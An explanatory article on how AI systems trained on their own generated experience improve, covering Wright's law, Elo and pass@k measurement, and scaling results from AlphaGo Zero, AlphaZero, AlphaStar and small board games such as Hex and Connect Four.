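# Improvement Curves of AI Systems Trained on Their Own Generated Experience

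## How a system learns from its own output, and how its progress is measured

Most machine-learning systems learn from material made by people, such as labelled photographs, books and records of expert games. Some learn mainly from data they produce during training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned from games against itself. Programs that prove theorems train on proofs they have found, and language models train on their own answers to mathematics and programming problems. Such data is called self-generated experience. An improvement curve plots a system's performance against the amount of this experience or the computation spent on it.

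Manufacturing has an older curve of the same kind. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by roughly the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. The rule implies diminishing returns, because each doubling requires building as many aircraft as were built before it. The dispute over whether AI could improve itself explosively depends partly on whether AI systems that train on their own output follow a similar rule.

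### The loop

A system trains on self-generated experience by repeating three steps: it generates attempts, something selects or scores them, and the system trains on the result. Each pass through these steps is called a round. A student with algebra problems and an answer key can learn the same way. The student tries each problem several times, checks the final answers, discards the working behind the wrong ones, and studies the working behind the right ones until the method comes easily. The next evening, the student solves some problems that were too hard the day before, and so has new working to study.

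In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran almost exactly this loop on Google's PaLM 2 language models. The model wrote many solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and an automatic check scored each solution 1 or 0. Training raised the probability of the solutions that scored 1. Training restarted from the original model each round, so only the quality of the data improved from one round to the next.

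The verifier is whatever decides which outputs are good. It may be the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, a stored answer, or the model's own judgement. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles: a proposer writes the tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier gives feedback. In the PaLM 2 experiment, the model was only the solver. In a closed loop, the model is also the verifier, with no outside check, and in the extreme case it is the proposer too.

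### Why the loop can add anything

A system can learn something new from its own output if a verifier checks that output, because checking is often much easier than solving. Sudoku is the standard example. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds that people can make checking easier still by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in ten attempts. Out of 100 attempts, about ten will match the answer key, and training on those ten makes the model solve the problem far more often. Although the model could already produce the right solution, it needed the key to identify which attempts were correct.

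In the same example, if all 100 attempts fail, none are kept and the model learns nothing. On some other tasks, checking an answer takes longer than producing one. Wei notes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it works.

Search is the other source of new information. A game-playing network alone picks a move without looking ahead. A tree search guided by that network plays better because it tries out many continuations under the rules of the game before picking. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used this gap in strength to train the network and named the method expert iteration. The search acts as the expert, the network learns to imitate its moves, and the improved network then guides a stronger search. The gap limits how much the network can improve in one round, and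 its actual improvement depends on how well it imitates the search.

A more theoretical objection comes from information theory. Under the standard definitions of Claude Shannon and Andrey Kolmogorov, a deterministic procedure cannot meaningfully increase the information in its input. Yet AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm, and ended as a large network with superhuman play. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to those definitions' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone, whereas a learner with limited computing power can gain new information from the result of a long calculation.

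Their measure of what such a learner can extract from data is epiplexity, roughly the amount of reusable structure. To show that computation can create this structure, they trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of 64 two-state cells that a fixed rule updates 48 times from a random start. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns, which the model mastered quickly because there was little to learn. Rule 30 produces output that the model could not predict, so again it learned almost nothing. Under rule 54, the prediction error fell slowly and the model absorbed considerable structure. The three programs are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation alone does not guarantee useful structure; the output has to be hard for the learner but still learnable. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) takes the idea furthest by pretraining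 on self-play with no natural data, and finds that what the model learns carries over to natural datasets it has never seen.

### Compute, Elo rating and pass@k

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or processor-hours, used to generate data and train on it. In self-play with search, generating the data takes most of the compute. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) calculated training compute by multiplying four numbers: training steps, new positions per step, simulated continuations per move, and the operations needed to run the network once. They left out the operations used to update the network because their programs ran it forwards about 2,000 times for each update.

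Performance is harder to pin down, since a game result depends on the opponent. The Elo rating, familiar from chess, rests on a simple model that gives each player a positive number γ, the playing strength. Player A's expected share of the points against player B is then

γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

A player of strength 3 takes three quarters of the points from a player of strength 1. The rating R is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

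R = 400 × log₁₀ γ.

A player rated 400 points above its opponent is ten times as strong, which means odds of ten to one and an expected score of about 91%. Doubling a player's strength raises its rating by 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, and a player twice as strong as its opponent has an expected score of two thirds.

Now suppose a program gains c rating points for every tenfold increase in training compute C, so that R = a + c × log₁₀ C. Dividing by 400 gives log₁₀ γ = a/400 + (c/400) × log₁₀ C, which is the same as

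γ = constant × C^α, with α = c/400.

A straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in playing strength. A slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute gives an exponent of 1, so doubling the compute doubles the strength. With a slope of 200, the exponent is 0.5, and doubling the strength takes four times the compute. Measured exponents for small board games run from about 0.5 to 1.3. Neumann and Gros point out that researchers sometimes missed power laws in game-playing systems because these appear as straight lines on the Elo scale.

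*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes the limits of Elo ratings. The ratings are relative, so adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. Elo also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C, so the ratings are worthless for players of rock-paper-scissors. Jones anchored the scale by setting perfect play to zero, which is possible only in games small enough for a program to play perfectly. A rating also applies only to a network using a given amount of search during the match, since more search makes the same network stronger.

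For mathematics and programming problems the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. They estimated pass@k by drawing n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

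1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With one correct attempt out of four and k = 2, it is 3/6, so the estimate is 50%. The tempting shortcut, taking the success rate of 25% and computing 1 − 0.75², gives 44%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

When k is large, pass@k gives heavy weight to rare successes. In an example from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, while at a rate of 0.01% the chance is only 2.5%. Pass@1 and pass@k can therefore move in opposite directions, so whether a model has improved can depend on k. On a test of two problems that a model solves in 50% and 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is about 26% and its pass@256 about 96%. If training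 moves the two rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 drops to 51%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In its mathematical model, once different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem.

### Wright's law

Wright's finding has a compact form. If C(1) is the cost of the first unit and x is cumulative output, the cost of a unit is

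C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b).

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −b. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a study of investment in such technologies, calls this factor the progress ratio. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b).

Engineers name a curve after its progress ratio. On an 80% curve, close to what Wright found for aircraft, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100 units of labour, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Ten doublings raise cumulative output 1,024-fold and reduce the labour per aircraft to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its initial level. Labour per aircraft first halves around the ninth aircraft, again around the 74th and a third time around the 640th. Each halving takes about 8.6 times the cumulative output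 of the one before, but the formula sets no minimum above zero.

Slopes differ between products. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, fitted the formula to Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber and got b = 0.47, a saving of 27.9% per doubling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reserves "experience curve" for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. Improvement curves in AI need the same distinction between the data and the fitted formula, because several shapes can pass through the same few points.

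### Three shapes and three kinds of ceiling

Three shapes recur in the results on self-generated experience. A power law multiplies the output by a fixed factor for each doubling of the input. A log-linear curve adds a fixed number of points per doubling. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. In invented numbers:

| Experience | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
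|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (× 1.5 per doubling) | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 | 76 | 114 |
| Log-linear (+ 10 per doubling) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| S-shaped (ceiling at 100) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 94 | 98 |

Between 4 and 16 units, the S-shaped curve gains 30 points per doubling and looks log-linear. Only data over a longer range can distinguish the two shapes. Each training run of Jones's Hex programs traced a rough S, rising from random play to a plateau with a nearly straight stretch in between.

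The shape of an improvement curve can also depend on the measure. Suppose strength grows in proportion to compute, and the opponent is a fixed program that used 100 units of compute. The learner takes 1% of the points with 1 unit, 9% with 10 units, 50% with 100 units, 91% with 1,000 units and 99% with 10,000 units. Strength follows a power law in compute, but when plotted against the logarithm of compute, Elo rises in a straight line and the share of points follows an S-curve.

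A curve may flatten because the system is approaching the best possible performance on the task. Neumann and Gros tested their largest Connect Four networks against a program that plays perfectly and confirmed that their curves flattened at that limit.

The test itself may also impose a ceiling. No model can score above 100%, and test procedures usually cap the length of an answer, measured in tokens (word fragments), and count an unfinished answer as wrong. In Yang's tests of a small language model, a cap of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of answers before reinforcement learning and 12% after. At 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. Part of the apparent gain at the 8,000-token cap therefore came from the trained model writing shorter answers.

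The third possibility is a ceiling of the method, where better performance exists and the test could measure it, but the loop has stopped making progress toward it. Singh and colleagues saw gains shrink after a couple of rounds and suspected overfitting to a small set of training problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the early plateaus of many self-play loops for language models to new tasks that contain no more learnable structure for the model, because they have become trivial or are too hard. A change of method can raise this ceiling, which makes it very different from perfect play for forecasting.

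### Moving along a curve and shifting it

When a Go program plays more games while its network size, search and training algorithm stay the same, it moves along its improvement curve. If its developers enlarge the network or rewrite the algorithm, they shift the curve, and the same number of games leads to a different playing strength. A record of progress over several years often includes both kinds of change, so if we fit a single line to it, we attribute to experience some gains that came from redesign.

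Mishina's B-17 study shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, and a single curve in cumulative output fits the data well. But monthly production peaked in March 1944, and by December an airframe took 21,357 hours, even though cumulative output had kept growing. Wright's law cannot explain this rise. Mishina explained the data better with two other variables, the current rate of output and the highest rate the plant had ever reached. At rates it had reached before, the plant moved back and forth along a cost curve as it sped up and slowed down. A new record rate forced managers to reorganise the flow of work, which permanently lowered the whole curve. On this view, a plant that stops scaling up also stops learning. The evidence comes from one factory, and the changeover to a newer bomber may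 have distorted the figures for the last months.

A curve's slope can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has closely followed Wright's law, but that since around 2010 it has fallen faster with each doubling of cumulative output.

### The choice of horizontal axis

The horizontal axis may show games, rounds, compute or calendar time, and the choice affects both the shape of a curve and the ranking of methods. Neumann and Gros found that large networks reach higher ratings than small ones from the same number of positions. But large networks need more computation per position, so small networks do better when the compute budget is small. Rounds are an even less precise unit, since a round may hold a thousand examples or a million. The spacing of the axis also affects how a curve looks. In the log-linear row of the table, half the total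 gain comes in the first 8 of 64 units, so the curve seems to flatten early on an evenly spaced axis, though every doubling adds the same 10 points.

Calendar time needs the most care, because a curve plotted against it also depends on how fast output grows. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with a plain exponential fall in cost over time, using records of 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the two were nearly indistinguishable because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that under perfectly steady exponential growth the two laws fit the same data equally well. On the same 80% curve as before, if cumulative output doubles every year,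 cost falls 20% a year and stands at 11% of its initial level after ten years. If the factory only repeats its first year's output, cumulative output after ten more years is 11 times the first year's, and cost has fallen only to 46%. In AI, where developers have raised training compute very quickly, playing strength plotted against years can therefore climb exponentially even if each doubling of compute still improves it by the same proportion.

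## AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration: learning from search

The best-known curve of this kind is AlphaGo Zero's, which DeepMind plotted against days of training. AlphaGo Zero learns by expert iteration, with a tree search as the expert.

### How search improves on the network

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Before training, the probabilities and the value are essentially random.

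For each move in a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position, at each step taking the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and N is the total number of simulations across all moves from that position. Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached by the simulations that took the move, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the average for every move on the path to it. At first, the second term favours moves with a high probability, but it shrinks as visits accumulate, and the choice then depends mostly on Q(a).

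In an invented example with two moves and c = 1, the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. The positions after A have an average value of 0, and those after B an average of 0.2. The first few simulations go to A, but by the end A has about 155 visits and B about 1,445, or about 10% and 90% of the total.

The search looks ahead and also averages many evaluations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that individual errors tend to cancel out in this averaging. In the first rounds the evaluations are worthless, and the only reliable information comes from finished games, where the rules determine the winner.

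For every position, the program stores the share of visits each move received, π, and the eventual winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result and the second pulls the probabilities towards the visit shares. In the example, the network moves from 80:20 towards 10:90. The next search therefore starts out favouring B, and the simulations it previously spent on A can go to the opponent's replies to B. With the same 1,600 simulations it now plays better, which gives the network a better target.

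By the end of DeepMind's longest run, the network had learned a great deal from search. Playing its first choice with no lookahead, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using tree search on 176 graphics processors. Search raised the network's rating to 5,185, a gain of more than 2,000 points, so the network could still learn from it.

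As safeguards, AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the starting move probabilities so that the search could try any move, and used a new network to generate games only if that network won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

### Expert iteration on Hex

Anthony and colleagues developed the same loop independently. Their first version appeared before the AlphaGo Zero paper, but after DeepMind had submitted that paper. They worked on a small 9 × 9 version of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

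The expert iteration experiments measured the two halves of a round separately. In the first half, a network trained to imitate a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move won 87 of 162 games against that search, without doing any search itself. In the second half, the network guided the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, a lead of about 600 Elo points, even though running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%, a lead of about 40 Elo points. A network trained on the share of visits the search gave to each move was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the chosen moves, although the two predicted the search's moves about equally well.

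After many more rounds, their program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. MoHex 1.0 was a former champion program with hand-written knowledge of Hex. A newer version, about 250 rating points stronger on a larger board, was not available for a match. The program was still improving when training stopped. AlphaGo Zero later used roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

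### Three days and forty days

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero used a network of 20 residual blocks, each a standard module of several layers. It started from random play and generated 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

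Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The human-trained network still predicted professional moves more accurately, at 54% against 49%, so the self-taught player was not winning by playing more like a professional.

The second run, with 40 blocks, also started from random play and generated 29 million games in 40 days. The finished program had a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Discover magazine reported that AlphaGo Zero passed Master after 21 days, but a reader of the paper, in the online discussion *alpha go zero comments*, said it took about 35 days.

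The results at 36 hours, 72 hours, 21 days and 40 days do not form a single improvement curve. The first two come from a small network and the last two from a large one, which did not continue from where the small one stopped. DeepMind had also retuned the search settings in between. After its own first 4.9 million games, the large network would have had a different rating from the small one's, so a single curve would mix the effect of more training with the effects of changing the network and search settings.

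Changing a network's design can shift the improvement curve substantially without any new games. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games. Replacing the older type of layers with residual blocks raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more, for a total gain of some 1,200 points.

### Gains per day and per doubling

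The runs cannot form one curve, but we can compare the slopes within them if we assume that each run produced games at a steady rate. For the first 36 hours, we can only calculate a minimum gain. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows an older program, Crazy Stone, at about 1,900 points. Random play, where the run started, is weaker than that, and AlphaGo Lee, whose level the run reached, had 3,739, so the gain was at least 1,800 points.

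In the next 36 hours, the program went from matching AlphaGo Lee to beating it 100 to 0. A perfect score over 100 games implies, with 95% confidence, a true win rate above 97%, or a lead of at least 600 rating points. In the longer training run, the final program was rated 327 points above Master, and its 89 to 11 score against Master implies a similar lead of 360.

| Stretch of training | Games (millions) | Elo gain | Per day | Per doubling of games |
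|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks, start to hour 36 | 0 to 2.45 | at least 1,800 | at least 1,200 | undefined from zero |
| 20 blocks, hours 36 to 72 | 2.45 to 4.9 | at least 600 | at least 400 | at least 600 |
| 40 blocks, days 21 to 40 | 15 to 29 | about 330 | about 17 | about 350 |

Between the last two rows, the gain per day falls by a factor of at least 23, while the gain per doubling of games falls by a factor of at least 1.7. Most of the apparent flattening therefore comes from plotting strength against time instead of doublings of games. Early on, 36 hours were enough to double the number of games, but by the end 19 days were not quite enough. A gain of 350 points per doubling still multiplies playing strength by more than seven.

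The last row is the least certain. If AlphaGo Zero reached Master's level only after 35 days, the same 327 points would equal 65 per day and about 1,700 per doubling, which would mean that progress per doubling had sped up. The 327-point gain could also be too high, because players had 0.4 seconds per move on the learning curve but 5 seconds in the final ratings. With 5 seconds, AlphaGo Zero may already have been ahead of Master on day 21, which would make the later gain smaller. The slope per doubling is therefore only a rough estimate, although the slowdown per day is clear.

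Part of any real slowdown may come from the training schedule. DeepMind cut the size of the network's updates in stages, to a hundredth of the initial size after 600,000 of the 3.1 million training steps. Nobody has worked out perfect play on a full-size Go board, so the ratings cannot show how close the program came to it.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It no longer used Go's symmetries or test games between old and new networks, and it kept almost all settings the same across games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, each for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*). Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

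They recorded when each network passed an established program and how the finished network did in a match. Together the two results give an estimate of how much the curve rose after the crossing:

| Game | Program passed | Step of crossing | Final match | Implied gain after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | about 50 points |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 | 91% wins | about 400 points |
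| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 74,000 | 61% wins against three-day AlphaGo Zero | at least 680 points |

The Go figure adds AlphaZero's lead of about 80 points over the three-day AlphaGo Zero to AlphaGo Zero's lead of at least 600 over AlphaGo Lee. The gains per doubling of training steps are about 40 points in chess, 150 in shogi and at least 210 in Go. These estimates are rough, because the matches allowed far more thinking time than the games used for the learning curves, and the three stretches of training start at different stages. Still, the chess curve clearly flattened most, soon after 300,000 steps and only slightly above Stockfish's level. The shogi curve levelled off much further above Elmo's level, and progress in Go slowed least.

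The plateau in AlphaZero's chess rating is partly due to how Elo measures skill. Experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and a strong enough player can draw most games against an even stronger one. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, which suggests a larger difference in skill than 50 Elo points.

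There are two AlphaZero curves for Go. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported a 34-hour run of 21 million games that passed AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 training steps. A later 13-day run passed it after 74,000. Both runs lasted 700,000 steps, so the longer one probably generated more new games per step, a difference that a plot against training steps doesn't show.

### When self-play goes in circles

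A program that keeps beating its previous version is not always getting better. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock loses to a successor that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to rock. After three rounds, the agent is back where it started. If each version won ten of eleven games against its predecessor, a rating calculated by adding up those leads would still rise by 400 Elo points per round indefinitely.

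Oscillation is less of a problem in Go because both players see the whole board. Every position has a best move that holds up against any reply, and the search checks many replies before choosing a move. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, any fixed choice loses to something, and the only safe strategy is to mix all three at random. AlphaGo Zero's training showed none of the oscillation that earlier researchers had warned of.

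StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies partly out of each other's sight, has the same structure on a huge scale, since each type of army is weak against some other type. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured the effect in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a simplified version of their training. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of their preferred mixture of opponents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was about 70% for the mixture but 46% for plain self-play, which means the self-play agent typically had an earlier version that could beat it more often than not.

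The classic remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new agent against all past versions equally. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mixture of strategies converges to one that no opponent can exploit. But it wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time, and in the same tests it reached a rating of only 1,143. AlphaStar therefore chose each past opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive constant. If p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them.

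DeepMind built a league around this rule. Its three main agents, one for each playable race, played 35% of their games in self-play and most of the rest against past players. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents. Six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that no other player in the league could beat. An exploiter only has to expose a weakness that the main agents must then fix, so it doesn't have to be good in general. After an exploiter found a weakness, the program saved a copy of it as a permanent opponent and often reset it to look for another. In the simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

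The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Anonymous games against people on the official server measured the agents' strength outside the league. The agents ranked in the top 16% of players before league training, in the top 0.5% after 27 days and in the top 0.15% at the end. Three points are too few to determine the shape of the improvement curve, but they rule out the possibility that the agents were only cycling through strategies without getting stronger overall.

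Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, and league training penalized them throughout for straying from that human style. In the simplified tests, agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents trained with it. Go's rules and a tree search were enough to find good moves starting from random play, but random actions in StarCraft almost never produce a working strategy, so self-play had little to improve on.

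## Hex, Connect Four and Pentago: self-play measured up to perfect play

In small board games, researchers can afford to train hundreds of networks and compare them with a program that never makes a mistake. They can't do this in Go or StarCraft, because nobody knows what perfect play looks like and full-scale training runs cost too much to repeat hundreds of times.

### Hex on seven board sizes

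Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The work took about 500 hours of GPU time. Jones rated the snapshots against each other and used MoHex, the program that Anthony and colleagues had played against, to set the rating for perfect play at zero.

Each training run traced an S-shape, but Jones was mainly interested in the frontier formed by the highest-rated snapshot from any run at each amount of training compute. On every board size, the frontier stayed near random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and leveled off at perfect play.

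This frontier is a straight line across the improvement curves of networks of different sizes. Each network eventually levels off, and the frontier keeps rising because a larger one takes over. A developer who only generated more games for the same network would therefore see the gains run out sooner.

Each step in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven and the compute needed to rise above random play by about four. Over the six steps from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, these factors compound to about 118,000 and 4,100. The pattern was regular enough for Jones to extrapolate to larger boards from experiments on small ones, which took much less compute. If it continued, perfect play on an 11 × 11 board would take about 49 times as much compute as on a 9 × 9 board.

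Each cell can be empty or hold either player's stone, so the 17 extra cells of a 9 × 9 board multiply the number of possible arrangements by 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. A factor of seven is small by comparison, so the networks can't have been learning positions one at a time.

### A game of random numbers

A slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute gives an exponent of 1.25, so a player with twice its opponent's compute should score about 70%. Jones summarised the result as a slightly lower two thirds, and noticed that a much simpler game gives exactly that number.

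In the simpler game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. With n draws against m, the chance of winning is n / (n + m). This is the Elo formula with playing strength equal to the number of draws, so the exponent is 1.

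Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts, however the attempts' scores are distributed, provided that ties have zero probability. Jones suggested that a Hex player might have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins. The exponent was much lower in the next two games that researchers measured, although this explanation alone would suggest the same exponent in other games.

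### Connect Four and Pentago

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6 × 6 board, rotating one quarter of it after each move, and try to line up five. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes on both games, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 players for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

In both games the strength of the best players grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. Applying the same formula to Jones's data, Neumann and Gros got an exponent of roughly 1.3 for Hex. The differences add up quickly:

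| Game | Exponent | Score with 2 × compute | Score with 10 × compute | Compute needed to double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% | 1.7 × |
| Random numbers | 1 | 67% | 91% | 2 × |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 3.5 × |

With twice the compute, the score is 2^α / (2^α + 1), where α is the exponent. For Connect Four, α is 0.55, so 2^α is about 1.46 and the score is 1.46 / 2.46, or about 59%.

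In Hex, strength grew faster than compute, while in the other two games it grew much more slowly. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The games differ, but so do the networks, which Jones made both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left nearly all training settings at the defaults of a public software library, and expect that tuning could change the exponents. I'd therefore treat 0.55 as a property of a game together with a training method, and the agreement between Connect Four and Pentago as weaker evidence of a general law than it first appears.

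They measured the effect of network size separately. With enough training for compute not to matter, strength grew as the number of network parameters N to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Combining this with the compute result gives the best network size for a budget C. If strength grows as N^0.88 and also as C^0.55, then

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62.

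A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a network about four times as large and train it about 2.4 times as much. The best sizes in the experiments closely matched this prediction. By this account, training each network until it stops improving wastes compute, because a larger network would have made better use of the last part of it.

By the Connect Four and Pentago rule, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small for their compute, which may be another reason AlphaGo Zero improved slowly in its final weeks of training. The rule comes from simple networks on small boards, so extending it to residual networks on a full Go board is only suggestive. But both programs' curves have the long, nearly flat tails that an undersized network would produce.

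### Trading training for search

A program can also use compute during a match, by searching more before each move. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could keep the same rating with about one-fifteenth as much compute during play.

Whether extra training reduces total compute depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program takes 1 million units of compute to train and 15 units per game, while an equally strong one takes 10 million to train and 1 unit per game. The second uses 14 fewer units per game, so its total is lower after about 643,000 games. Expert iteration relies on the same trade-off between compute for training and compute during play.

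The exchange has limits, because a program can't search less than one position and a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four networks the same compute per move, so the larger ones ran fewer simulations. Ratings rose steadily with size among the smaller networks, but the trend did not hold for the largest. When every player had more compute per move, it extended to larger networks.

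### Where the curves end

When an improvement curve flattens, one way to find out whether the method has failed is to test it against a stronger opponent. If that opponent still wins comfortably, there was more to learn. In Connect Four, the largest networks had little left to learn, since they came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which corresponds to an expected score of about 49% against it. Their ratings had followed the straight line up to that point.

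For Pentago, Neumann and Gros built a nearly perfect opponent from their best network, giving it ten times the usual search and a four-terabyte database of optimal moves for the first half of the game. The curve again flattened as the networks approached the opponent's level. Jones's best Hex players matched MoHex. In all three games, self-play kept improving the players until they neared perfect play.

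The ceiling at perfect play changes forecasts about who stays ahead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, separate measures on which a developer with a faster-growing budget keeps its lead from measures on which rivals eventually catch up, and they put game performance in the first group. That is right on the straight part of the curve, but the lead disappears once both developers' systems play perfectly. Until then, at 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer whose compute grows tenfold a year adds about 115 points a year to its lead over one whose compute triples.

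A rating from ordinary matches can't establish that a program plays perfectly, because it covers only the positions that come up in those matches. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained their own AlphaZero program on Connect Four and used a solver to check 60 of its self-play games. Every game contained at least one mistake. The program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in these games, but in only 33 of 56 positions (59%) reached by random moves.

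Some of those mistakes were harmless because they only delayed a win, and the solver ranks a slow win below a fast one. But in 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player still won because the opponent, the same program, failed to keep its advantage. Neumann and Gros similarly found that, on positions from random games, even their largest networks' move probabilities without search were far from the solver's.

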